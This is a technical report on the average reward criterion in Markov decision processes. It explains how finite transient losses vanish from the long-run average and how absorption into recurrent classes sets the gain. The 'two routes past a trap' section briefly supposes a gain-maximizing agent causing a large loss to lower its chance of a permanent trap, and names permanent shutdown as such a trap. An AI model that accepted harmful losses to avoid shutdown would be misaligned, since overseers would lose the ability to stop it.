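# Why the long-run average reward criterion ignores finite transient losses

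## Markov decision processes and the average reward criterion

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in a world that responds partly at random. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many tasks modeled as MDPs have no natural end, so researchers have to choose how to turn an endless stream of rewards into one score. The average reward criterion uses the long-run average reward per step, which no finite early loss can change.

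### States, actions and policies

At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. This report considers only finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards.

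Boutilier and Puterman (1995), in *Process-Oriented Planning and Average-Reward Optimality*, model an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and keeps a laboratory tidy. A state consists of the robot's location (five places), how tidy the lab is (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether mail is waiting. That makes 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 states. The robot has eight actions, including tidying, pouring coffee and staying put. It does not control some events; for instance, new mail might arrive with probability 0.2 at any step. The rewards are penalties for undelivered mail, unanswered coffee requests and mess.

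A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, and that rule depends only on the current state. It is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each state, and randomized if it assigns probabilities over actions. The robot has $8^{400}$ deterministic stationary policies, a finite number but too many to search by brute force.

Once the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the agent has no decisions left to make. What remains is a Markov chain, a process that hops between states with probabilities

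$$p_\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

A chain has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, the process stays at A or moves to B, each with probability 1/2. It always moves from B to C and from C to D. From D, it stays at D or returns to C, each with probability 1/2. Once it reaches C, it never returns to A or B.

A and B are transient states, which the process visits only finitely many times. C and D form a recurrent class, a set of states that the process never leaves after entering and whose members it keeps visiting forever. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give a formal test based on the expected number of visits to a state when the process starts there, including the initial visit. The state is transient if this number is finite and recurrent if it is infinite. The number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …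 = 2 for A, 1 for B, and infinite for C and D.

Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class, and it can have several. Suppose that B instead leads to C or D with equal probability, and that the process never leaves either state once it arrives. Then {C} and {D} are separate recurrent classes, and the process ends up in one of them at random.

### Four kinds of MDP

Each stationary policy in an MDP produces a Markov chain, so theorists classify MDPs by the chains their policies can produce. Four types are common.

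In a unichain MDP, every deterministic stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class and possibly some transient states. A machine that has to warm up is an example. In the state "cold", the operator can choose fast heating, which always works in one step, or slow heating, which works with probability 1/2 at each step. Once the machine is "warm", it stays in that state forever. Under either choice, {warm} is the only recurrent class.

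In a communicating MDP, every state can be reached from every other under some policy. For example, suppose an agent can choose "stay" or "switch" in each of two rooms. This MDP is communicating because the agent can always get from one room to the other. It is not unichain, though, because the policy that chooses "stay" in both rooms has two recurrent classes. Boutilier and Puterman expect planning problems to be unichain only rarely, because an agent can usually go to some part of its world and stay there. Their office robot's MDP is communicating.

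A weakly communicating MDP has a set of states that can all be reached from one another, plus other states that are transient under every policy. The two rooms become an example if we add an entrance hall whose only door leads into the first room and locks behind the agent.

An MDP is multichain if some policy has two or more recurrent classes. The simplest example has a state with two actions, "left" and "right", each leading to a different room without an exit. Boutilier and Puterman mention a robot that goes down stairs it cannot climb and an agent that breaks an egg. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) uses multichain MDPs to model actions that an agent cannot undo.

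The types overlap, and the small examples fall under them as follows.

| Example | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating | Multichain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine warming up | yes | no | yes | no |
| Two rooms | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two rooms and a hall | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fork | no | no | no | yes |

The meanings of "unichain" and "multichain" vary between papers. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, applies "unichain" to the chain of a single policy, while Dewanto and Gallagher apply it both to chains and to whole MDPs. The claim about a whole MDP is much stronger because it covers every policy. The two-room MDP is not unichain, although many of its policies are. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, use "multichain" loosely to mean a general MDP, with no restrictions on its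 structure.

This classification matters much more for average reward than for discounted reward. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best achievable average is the same from every starting state, but in a multichain MDP without that property, it can depend on the starting state. Theorists often rule out this dependence by assumption. For example, *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the MDP is communicating to guarantee a single optimal average for all starting states.

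### Two ways to score an endless stream of rewards

A policy's expected total reward, the obvious way to score it, usually diverges when the task never ends. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both have infinite totals, although the second is better. Boutilier and Puterman call direct comparison between such totals meaningless.

One remedy is discounting. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the discounted value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is

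$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_s^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(S_t,A_t)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_s^\pi$ is the expected value when the process starts in $s$ and the agent follows $\pi$. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the discounted sum cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two policies above have discounted values of 10 and 20. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that contribute substantially to the sum. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

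Discounting has a natural interpretation in some settings. Dewanto and Gallagher mention money, for which a factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step, and a process that stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. In that case, the expected undiscounted total up to the stopping time equals the discounted value.

The other remedy is to divide by time. The gain of a policy is its expected reward per step in the limit:

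$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_s^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(S_t,A_t)\right].$$

In a finite MDP, the long-run average reward, or gain, is finite for every stationary policy. A policy is gain optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any starting state.

When a chain has only one recurrent class, the gain is the sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by the long-run share of time the process spends there (LibreTexts, *Markov Chains with Rewards*). In the first four-state chain, the process spends one step in C for every two in D on average. If a step in C pays 0 and a step in D pays 3, the gain is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.

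The discounted value of the same chain at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 20.7 from D and 18.6 from C, because a process that starts in D receives reward sooner. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ converts these to per-step values of 2.07 and 1.86. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the scaled values are 2.007 and 1.987. For any stationary policy, $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma^\pi(s)$ approaches the gain as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### The case for the average

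In 1960, Ronald Howard studied average reward as a criterion that stays finite when total reward does not. He also introduced policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Discounting nevertheless became the usual choice in reinforcement learning, and since the 1990s advocates of average reward have mostly argued against using it by default.

Boutilier and Puterman first object that the discount factor is often arbitrary. They find a factor of 0.9 hard to justify for the office robot. It makes a reward that comes one step later worth 10% less, but the usual reasons for discounting are economic and have no clear counterpart in delivering mail.

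The choice can easily change which policy is best. Suppose that whenever the robot is in the office, it can choose between a small job that takes one step and gives a reward of 1 and a large job that takes ten steps and gives a reward of 15 at the last step. Always doing small jobs has a gain of 1, and always doing large ones has a gain of 1.5. But at $\gamma = 0.9$, the small jobs are worth 10 and the large ones only about 8.9, so a robot that maximizes discounted reward always does small jobs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the large jobs are worth about 143 and the small ones 100. The order flips just below $\gamma = 0.92$, so a designer who picked 0.9 by convention would have chosen the small jobs without noticing.

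Boutilier and Puterman accept that a discount factor very close to 1 may lead to much the same policies as the average criterion, but the algorithms can then converge very slowly or become numerically unstable. Dewanto and Gallagher cite several results in which the error of learning methods grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. They object only to what they call artificial discounting. When money earns interest or a machine faces a constant risk of failure, the environment itself determines the factor.

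The second argument is that the average reward criterion fits process-oriented problems. Boutilier and Puterman contrast these problems, which go on indefinitely, with goal-oriented ones, which end once the agent reaches a goal. Keeping a lab tidy is process-oriented because the robot has to keep doing it. They argue that the owner cares about how well the robot performs in its steady state, which is what the average measures.

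In 1993, Anton Schwartz made a related point about tasks in which the best behavior is a cycle that repeats forever, and *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* takes up the same argument. Schwartz also supplied an algorithm, R-learning. It has the same structure as Q-learning, the best-known method for discounted rewards, but measures each reward against an estimate of the average reward, as *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains.

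Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, likewise judged the average more appropriate than discounting for cyclical tasks, and tested R-learning on a grid world with random transitions and on a simulated robot. With careful tuning, R-learning beat Q-learning on both, which shows that the average was workable as an objective for learning. However, R-learning was also quite sensitive to how the agent explored, and sometimes got stuck in a suboptimal cycle.

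Dewanto and Gallagher also observe that researchers who train an agent on discounted rewards typically report its undiscounted return over runs of a fixed length. This return is closer to the gain than to the discounted return that the agent was trained to maximize.

The advantages of discounting are largely mathematical. It keeps the return finite and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, makes the Bellman operator a contraction. This operator improves an estimate of each state's value by looking one step ahead, and because it is a contraction, repeated updates converge to a single answer from any starting guess. The theory also holds for every type of MDP, so there is no need to check whether the MDP is unichain or communicating. Naik suggests that discounting is popular partly because it also works for episodic problems such as chess, where each game starts afresh, and most research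 has concentrated on those. These are good reasons to compute with a discount factor, but they have little bearing on whether the designer of a long-running system wants to maximize the discounted sum.

Recent work often justifies the average reward criterion by arguing that it suits the problem being studied. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes average reward as a natural formulation for continuing tasks and long-running control systems, with many statistical questions still open. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) prefers it for continuing control because long-run steady-state behavior determines performance. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) adopts it for continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning throughout its operation, and follows earlier authors who thought its emphasis on the long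 term was a natural match.

Naik makes the case for long-lived agents at greatest length. These agents make decisions and learn from the results throughout their lives, and the effects of a single decision may last as long as the agent does. In Naik's example, a Mars rover hits a rock on one expedition and damages a sensor, which it has to use on every later expedition.

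## How averaging erases a finite loss

If a rover spends a day stuck in sand and then drives as well as before, its long-run average reward is the same as it would have been without the delay, because the loss ends and the average is taken over an infinite future. A damaged sensor can lower the average because the rover earns less on every later expedition.

### A fixed loss over a growing number of steps

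Suppose two infinite sequences of rewards differ only in their first $k$ steps, and over those steps the second sequence totals $L$ less than the first. After any $T \ge k$ steps, the totals still differ by $L$, so the averages differ by $L/T$, which tends to 0 as $T$ grows. Therefore, if one sequence has a long-run average, the other has the same one.

In an MDP, chance can affect how long the early phase lasts, so the proof needs another step. Take a unichain MDP with $n$ states and fix a deterministic stationary policy. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps before the process enters the recurrent class, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, call the absorption time. From every transient state, some path of at most $n$ steps leads into the recurrent class. So there is a number $q > 0$ such that the process enters the class within $n$ steps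 with probability at least $q$, wherever it starts. The probability that it is still outside after $kn$ steps is at most $(1-q)^k$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le n\left(1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{n}{q}.$$

The expected total reward before absorption is at most $r_{\max}\,n/q$ in absolute value. This bound does not depend on $T$, so dividing it by $T$ gives a term that tends to 0 as $T$ grows. After absorption, the process stays in the recurrent class, where the average reward tends to the same value $g$ from every state. The gain is therefore $g$ from every starting state.

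The same result is visible in matrix form. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $r_\pi$ the vector of expected rewards in each state. The entries of the power $P_\pi^t$ are the probabilities of being in each state after $t$ steps. The gain is

$$g^\pi = P_\pi^{*}\, r_\pi, \qquad P_\pi^{*} = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P_\pi^{\,t}.$$

Each entry of $P_\pi^*$ is the long-run share of time that the process spends in the column's state when it starts in the row's state. As IISc's *Lecture 13 Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* points out, this limit of averages always exists, and it equals the ordinary limit of the powers of $P_\pi$ whenever there is one. In a chain that alternates between two states, the powers never converge, but each entry of their average converges to 1/2. With a single recurrent class, all rows of $P_\pi^*$ are identical,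 which *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) gives as the reason the gain is the same from every starting state.

The process visits a transient state only a finite number of times in expectation, so its share of the time tends to 0 and its whole column in $P_\pi^*$ is zero. For the four-state chain in the previous section, with states A, B, C and D,

$$P_\pi^{*} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1/3 & 2/3\\ 0 & 0 & 1/3 & 2/3\\ 0 & 0 & 1/3 & 2/3\\ 0 & 0 & 1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

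The rewards in A and B are multiplied by zero, so they cannot affect the gain, which is 2. The gain would still be 2 if each step in A had a reward of −1,000,000, although a process that started in A would lose an average of 2,000,000 there, because it spends an average of two steps in A.

### Careful and reckless

The smallest example has two states. In the start state, the agent chooses between two actions, "careful" and "reckless". Both lead to a second state, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The reward on the first step is 0 for careful and −1,000,000 for reckless.

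After $T$ steps, careful has an average of $1 - 1/T$ and reckless an average of $1 - 1{,}000{,}001/T$.

| Steps | Average of careful | Average of reckless | Gap in average | Gap in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.999999 | −0.000001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| $10^9$ | 0.999999999 | 0.998999999 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.999999999999 | 0.999998999999 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

The gap in total reward remains, but the gap in average reward shrinks to zero, and both gains equal 1. Changing the −1,000,000 to any other finite number would leave both gains at 1. The average reward criterion therefore ranks reckless and careful as equal, so an algorithm that only maximizes the gain may return either one.

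Lewis and Puterman give a milder version in Example 3.1 of *Bias Optimality*. In state 1, the reward is 100 for action $a$ and 1 for action $b$. Both actions lead to state 2, where the reward is 1 at every step forever. The gain is 1 in either case, although Lewis and Puterman say any rational decision-maker would clearly prefer $a$. They call the gain "underselective" because it can leave many policies tied for best.

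Lewis and Puterman also describe a warehouse manager who reorders stock whenever it falls below a level $s$ and orders enough to bring it up to a level $S$. Suppose one such rule has the lowest possible long-run average cost. The manager could follow any other ordering policy, however wasteful, for any finite time before switching to this rule and still achieve the lowest average cost. To distinguish between the tied policies, Lewis and Puterman compare their bias, which a later section covers.

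Engineers in model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan, have made the same complaint. Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022), in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, object that gain optimality overlooks transients. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, go further and call gain-optimal policies "arguably not highly suitable in practice". They object to the ties between policies with the same long-run average and to the neglect of short-term costs, since money now is usually worth more than money later.

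This is hard to reconcile with Boutilier and Puterman's view that the owner of an office robot cares about steady-state performance. The two sides probably disagree because they have different applications in mind. A few badly chosen trips in the robot's first hour matter little over years of service, so an owner loses almost nothing by ignoring them. But the reckless action's loss takes far longer to become negligible. If each step lasts a second, its average reward takes about 32 years to come within 0.001 of the careful action's, and about 32,000 years to come within 0.000001. For a machine with a service life of ten years, the limit is a poor guide to which action is better.

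### How large a loss can vanish

Averaging can erase even an infinite loss. Let $L(T)$ be the total loss up to step $T$. The loss lowers the gain by the limit of $L(T)/T$, which is 0 whenever $L(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. Suppose an agent that normally earns 1 per step earns 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later perfect square. By step $10^{12}$ it has lost a million, as much as the reckless agent lost at once. Its total loss keeps growing without bound, but its gain is still 1.

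Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, show that a policy can be gain optimal even when its total loss grows without bound. Their example has one state and two actions, a good one that gives a reward of 1 and a bad one that gives 0. It uses a series of checkpoints, each at least twice as far out as the one before. Between checkpoints, the policy takes the good action for a while and then the bad one, so that by the $n$th checkpoint it has taken the bad action in about one step out of $n$. With checkpoints at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, the policy has taken the bad action 100 million times in the first billion steps and about 77 billion times in the first trillion. The share of bad actions still tends to 0, so the average reward tends to 1, the maximum.

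Wang and Si can space the checkpoints so that a gain-optimal policy's losses grow faster than any given rate slower than $T$. They also prove that no policy's expected total reward can exceed $T$ times the optimal average by more than a constant that depends on the MDP.

In a finite MDP, only a policy that changes over time, as a learning agent's does, can have an unbounded loss that still vanishes from the average. A stationary policy's expected total reward stays within a fixed distance of $T$ times its gain, so its cumulative shortfall from the best possible average either stays bounded or grows in proportion to $T$.

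Losses do lower the gain if they keep recurring at a steady rate. A disaster that loses $L$ and happens once every $N$ steps on average, whether regularly or at random, lowers the gain by $L/N$. If the reckless loss of 1,000,000 recurred every billion steps, the gain would fall from 1 to 0.999, and if it recurred every million steps, the gain would fall to 0. If the disasters stop, even after a thousand of them, or their frequency falls toward zero, the gain is unchanged.

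The result can fail if the expected loss is infinite and single losses can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the first step gives a reward of $-2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and every later step gives a reward of 1. Each possible loss is finite, so every history has a long-run average of 1. But the expected loss is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The expected average over any number of steps is therefore minus infinity, and so is the gain. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, where rewards are bounded. With bounded rewards, even an early phase of infinite expected length has no effect on the gain, as long as it ends with probability 1.

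The result also depends on the process ending up in the same recurrent class despite an early mistake. In a multichain MDP, the mistake can lead to a different class, and the loss may then continue forever, which can lower the gain. The next section covers that case.

### Prefix-independence

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware call this property prefix-independence. A criterion is prefix-independent if replacing any finite beginning of an infinite history leaves its value unchanged. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2024) splits the definition into two requirements: adding a finite beginning must not change the value, and neither must removing one. The long-run average meets both, by the $L/T$ argument, but the total reward does not.

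Doyen and colleagues also derive a rule for the best value an agent can achieve under such a criterion. If the agent chooses the next state directly, a state's value is the highest value among the possible next states. If chance decides, it is the average of their values, weighted by probability. The rule does not include the reward for the step itself, whereas under discounting the value of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of what follows. In the careful and reckless example, both actions lead to a state with value 1, so the start state also has value 1, and the −1,000,000 does not affect it.

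Some stricter versions of the average are still prefix-independent. One is the window mean payoff, which also appears in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026). In the version with a fixed window, a history scores at least $\alpha$ if, from some point on, it can be divided into stretches that are no longer than the window and each average at least $\alpha$. Wang and Si's policy scores 0 because its runs of bad actions eventually become longer than any fixed window. The reckless action still scores 1, because rewards before the stretches begin don't count.

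### Rules that a finite beginning can break

Many requirements for a safe system have the form "this never happens". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety specification as one that requires every step of the history to stay within a permitted set. For example, a robot may be required always to avoid obstacles. Once it has hit one, nothing it does later can make the history acceptable.

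No prefix-independent criterion can express the rule that a certain event must never happen if the process can carry on as before after breaking it. Suppose such a criterion accepted exactly the histories in which the event never happens. Take an accepted history $h$ and prepend a finite history $u$ in which the event happens and the process then reaches the first state of $h$. By prefix-independence, the criterion must accept $uh$. But the event happens in $uh$, so the criterion must also reject it, which is a contradiction.

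The proof requires that the process can return to the state where $h$ starts. If the event permanently changes the state, for instance by wrecking the robot, the histories with and without it end differently, and their long-run averages can differ. So the conflict concerns disasters that have no lasting effect on the state, or at least none that affects later rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves a closely related result using a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay on the road or drive to the station and back. Any successful policy eventually stays on the road forever, so its average reward equals the reward for a step on the road. A policy that never visits the station has the same average. So for any choice of rewards for the individual moves, if a successful policy is optimal, a failing one is too. The same example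 works for the rule "never visit the station", because a car that visits once and then stays on the road has the same average as one that never leaves it.

A designer can avoid this by making the rewards depend on past events. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the relevant events and sets the rewards accordingly. For the petrol station, it records whether there have been zero, one or more than one visits, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every ω-regular objective, which answers a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The ω-regular objectives are a broad class of rules about infinite histories that includes safety rules. The drawback is that the enlarged problem is generally multichain, because a count of "more than one" can never return to one.

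*Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) describes a similar device for criteria based on the worst reward in a history. The device stores the worst reward so far as part of the state and uses it as the reward at every step. In the careful and reckless example, careful would then receive 0 forever and reckless −1,000,000 forever, so their gains would differ by a million. Both devices make the disaster count by turning a single loss into a permanent one, but this also changes the size of the loss, because a permanent loss has an infinite total.

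*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) translates a specification into average rewards only if it is an absolute liveness specification, which no finite beginning can violate. Formally, at least one history must satisfy the specification, and if a history $w$ satisfies it, so must $uw$ for every finite beginning $u$. "The robot eventually reaches the charger" and "from some point on, the robot never hits an obstacle" both qualify. "The robot never hits an obstacle" does not, because a single collision at the start violates it.

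Absolute liveness is slightly weaker than prefix-independence, since it requires a success to remain a success when a beginning is added, but not when one is removed. If the robot reaches the charger only at the first step, deleting that step turns a success into a failure. Kazemi and colleagues chose the restriction partly because adding a beginning does not change an average either. They also wanted the agent to learn in a single run without resets, which requires a goal that it cannot irrevocably fail early on.

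Their method uses the fact that finite losses vanish in the long-run average. An automaton tracks progress toward the specification and gives a reward of 1 for each step that counts as success. Since the automaton can get stuck, the agent may reset it at any time for a penalty. Suppose that every stationary policy that keeps resetting forever does so at least once per 100 steps on average. With a penalty of 100 or more, such a policy has a negative average, because it loses at least 1 per step to resets and earns at most 0.99. A policy that resets ten times and then stops resetting loses at least 1,000 in total, but the agent can recover from early mistakes this way without lowering its long-run average.

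The same fact lets a strategy fail the specification without lowering its average. Kazemi and colleagues describe one that resets after one successful step, then after two more, then after three more, and so on. It resets only about 1.4 million times in the first trillion steps, so its average is as high as that of a policy that stops resetting. But it resets infinitely often, so it fails the specification. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies whose choices depend only on the current state of the environment and the automaton, which rules out resets at ever longer intervals.

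## How the gain depends on where the agent settles

In a multichain MDP, an early mistake can lower the gain by changing which recurrent class the process ends up in.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) describes such mistakes in terms of irreversibility. In a communicating or weakly communicating MDP, an agent can always undo a mistake, because some policy leads back to where it was. Going back restores the gain the agent can achieve, but not the reward it lost on the way. In other MDPs, the agent may leave a region that it can never reach again or enter one that it can never leave. The paper's examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up and one that takes a risky route and damages its components. Yu and Heidt conclude that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

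### The absorption formula

Fix a stationary policy $\pi$ with recurrent classes $C_1,\dots,C_m$. Let $g_i$ be the gain inside $C_i$, which is the same from all of its states, and let $\alpha_i(s)$ be the probability that the process ends up in $C_i$ if it starts in $s$. As in the unichain case, the process is certain to be absorbed, so the probabilities $\alpha_i(s)$ add up to 1, and the reward before absorption vanishes from the average. This gives

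$$g^\pi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(s)\, g_i .$$

In *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wang and Atia (2026) describe the gain as an absorption-weighted average. Rewards collected on the way to a recurrent class do not appear in this average. The route affects the gain only through the absorption probabilities $\alpha_i(s)$.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) gives the matrix version. Let $U$ hold the transition probabilities among the transient states and $W_i$ those from the transient states into $C_i$. The entries of $(I-U)^{-1} = I + U + U^2 + \dots$ are the expected numbers of visits to each transient state. Multiplying this matrix by $W_i$ and summing each row gives the probability of absorption into $C_i$ from each transient state.

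Take the four-state chain from the first section, in the version where B leads to C or D with equal probability and the process never leaves either. From A, the process still stays or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. Then

$$(I-U)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-U)^{-1}W_C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 1/2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2\\ 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

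Starting from A, the process visits A twice and B once on average, then settles in C or D with probability 1/2 each. If the reward per step is 0 in C and 3 in D, the gain from A is 1.5.

### Two routes past a trap

A trap is a set of low-reward states that an agent cannot leave under any policy. Suppose an agent has to choose once between two routes, each of which leads either to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever, or to a good state, where the reward is 1 forever. The first route involves no initial loss and leads to the trap with probability 0.02. The second involves a one-time loss of 1,000,000 in reward and leads to the trap with probability 0.01.

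The absorption formula gives a gain of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98 for the free route and 0.99 for the paid one. An agent that maximizes the gain takes the paid route, and would do so even at a price of a trillion, because the price doesn't affect either gain.

Over $T$ steps after the choice, the expected totals are $0.98\,T$ and $0.99\,T - 1{,}000{,}000$.

| Steps after the choice | Free route | Paid route |
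|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 980,000 | −10,000 |
| $10^7$ | 9,800,000 | 8,900,000 |
| $10^8$ | 98,000,000 | 98,000,000 |
| $10^{10}$ | 9,800,000,000 | 9,899,000,000 |

The agent makes up the lost reward only after $10^8$ steps. In general, the number of steps needed is the lost reward divided by the product of the reduction in risk and the difference in gain between the good state and the trap. If each step lasts a second, $10^8$ steps take a little over three years, which could be worthwhile for a machine that will run for ten. But the agent would accept the same loss to lower the risk from 0.02 to 0.0199, and would then need about 317 years to make it up.

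So a gain-maximizing agent accepts any finite loss if doing so reduces the probability of a permanent one even slightly. It also turns down any finite bonus that comes with a slightly higher risk of the trap. This makes it extremely cautious about traps, but the loss of 1,000,000 could itself be a disaster, and the agent would cause it to make the trap one percentage point less likely. Permanent shutdown is a trap in this sense if it gives a reward of 0, which a later section discusses.

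A run that enters the trap has a long-run average of 0, and every other run has a long-run average of 1, so 0.98 and 0.99 are averages across runs. Suppose a random draw from 1 to 100 decides the outcome, and that the free route leads into the trap on a 1 or a 2 but the paid route only on a 1. The paid route then makes a difference only on a draw of 2, when it keeps the agent out of the trap. On a 1, the agent enters the trap either way, and on the other 98 draws it reaches the good state either way.

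For an owner of thousands of such agents, the expected gain is close to the average reward per agent per step, but an owner of one agent gets one of the two outcomes. The gain also does not reflect the spread between these outcomes, so the free route has the same gain as a route that always leads to a region with a reward of 0.98 per step.

Wang and Atia distinguish definitions of the long-run average that take the expectation before the limit from those that take the limit along each run before the expectation. The two can give different values for policies that depend on the whole history. They give the same value for a stationary policy in a finite MDP, because each run's average converges to the gain of the recurrent class it enters, and the expected value of those limits is the policy's gain.

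### The two nested equations

To find the best policy in a multichain MDP, an algorithm has to solve two equations together. Let $g^*(s)$ be the highest gain that any policy achieves from $s$. The first equation is

$$g^*(s) = \max_{a}\; \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, g^*(s').$$

Let $A^*(s)$ be the set of actions that attain this maximum, which are the actions that preserve the best attainable gain. The second equation is

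$$g^*(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A^*(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, h(s') \Big\}.$$

The relative value $h(s)$ measures roughly how much starting in $s$ adds to the total reward beyond what the gain accounts for. The equations determine $g^*$ uniquely but have infinitely many solutions for $h$. Given any solution, a policy is gain optimal if in every state it takes an action that attains the maximum in the second equation.

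The first equation, which Doyen and colleagues derived for prefix-independent criteria, contains no rewards. In the two-route example, it gives $g^*(\text{start}) = \max\{0.98, 0.99\} = 0.99$. Only the paid route attains this maximum, so it is the only action included in the second equation at the start. If $h$ is 0 in the trap and in the good state, the second equation gives $h(\text{start}) = -1{,}000{,}000 - 0.99$. The price appears in $h$ but cannot affect the choice of route, because the first equation has already determined it.

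The first equation is not enough by itself. Wang and Atia point out that any function with the same value in every state satisfies it, whatever the rewards are. The equation also allows the agent to procrastinate forever. Suppose the agent in the good state can either work for a reward of 1 or idle for a reward of 0, and stays there either way. Both actions belong to $A^*$, because an agent that idles for one step can start working at the next and still attain the best gain. But an agent that idles at every step has a gain of 0. The second equation excludes idling because $1 + h$ is greater than $0 + h$.

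The order of the two equations matters as well. Wang and Atia explain it by looking at an agent with many steps $t$ still to go. The best total it can expect from a state $s'$ is roughly $t\,g^*(s') + h(s')$, so the value of an action is roughly

$$t \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,g^*(s') + r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s').$$

As $t$ grows, any fixed difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in the other two terms, so the gain comes first and rewards only break ties. In the two-route example, the first term is larger for the paid route by $0.01\,t$, which exceeds the price once $t > 10^8$.

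In a small example by Zurek and Chen, the restriction to $A^*$ is essential. From the start, the agent can go to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or collect an immediate reward of 1 and go to a room that gives $1-\varepsilon$ per step forever. With $h = 0$ in every room, a maximum over all actions would pick the second room, because the immediate reward is 1 for going there and 0 for going to the first. The restriction rules this out, since going to the second room lowers the attainable gain by $\varepsilon$. Adding a multiple $c\,g^*$ to $h$ would also work without the restriction, but $c$ has to be at least $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100, the number of steps it takes for the lower reward per step to cancel the immediate reward of 1.

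In unichain, communicating and weakly communicating MDPs, $g^*$ is the same in every state. Every action then preserves it, because an average of equal numbers is that same number. The first equation therefore holds automatically, $A^*(s)$ contains all the actions, and the second equation alone determines the gain.

Policy gradient methods that maximize the gain also treat recurrent and transient states differently. These methods repeatedly adjust a policy's action probabilities in the direction that increases its gain. Lee and Ryu derive the gradient for multichain MDPs, for policies that give every action a positive probability. In recurrent states, the gradient depends on the rewards and on relative values, while in transient states it depends only on the expected gain from following the current policy after each action.

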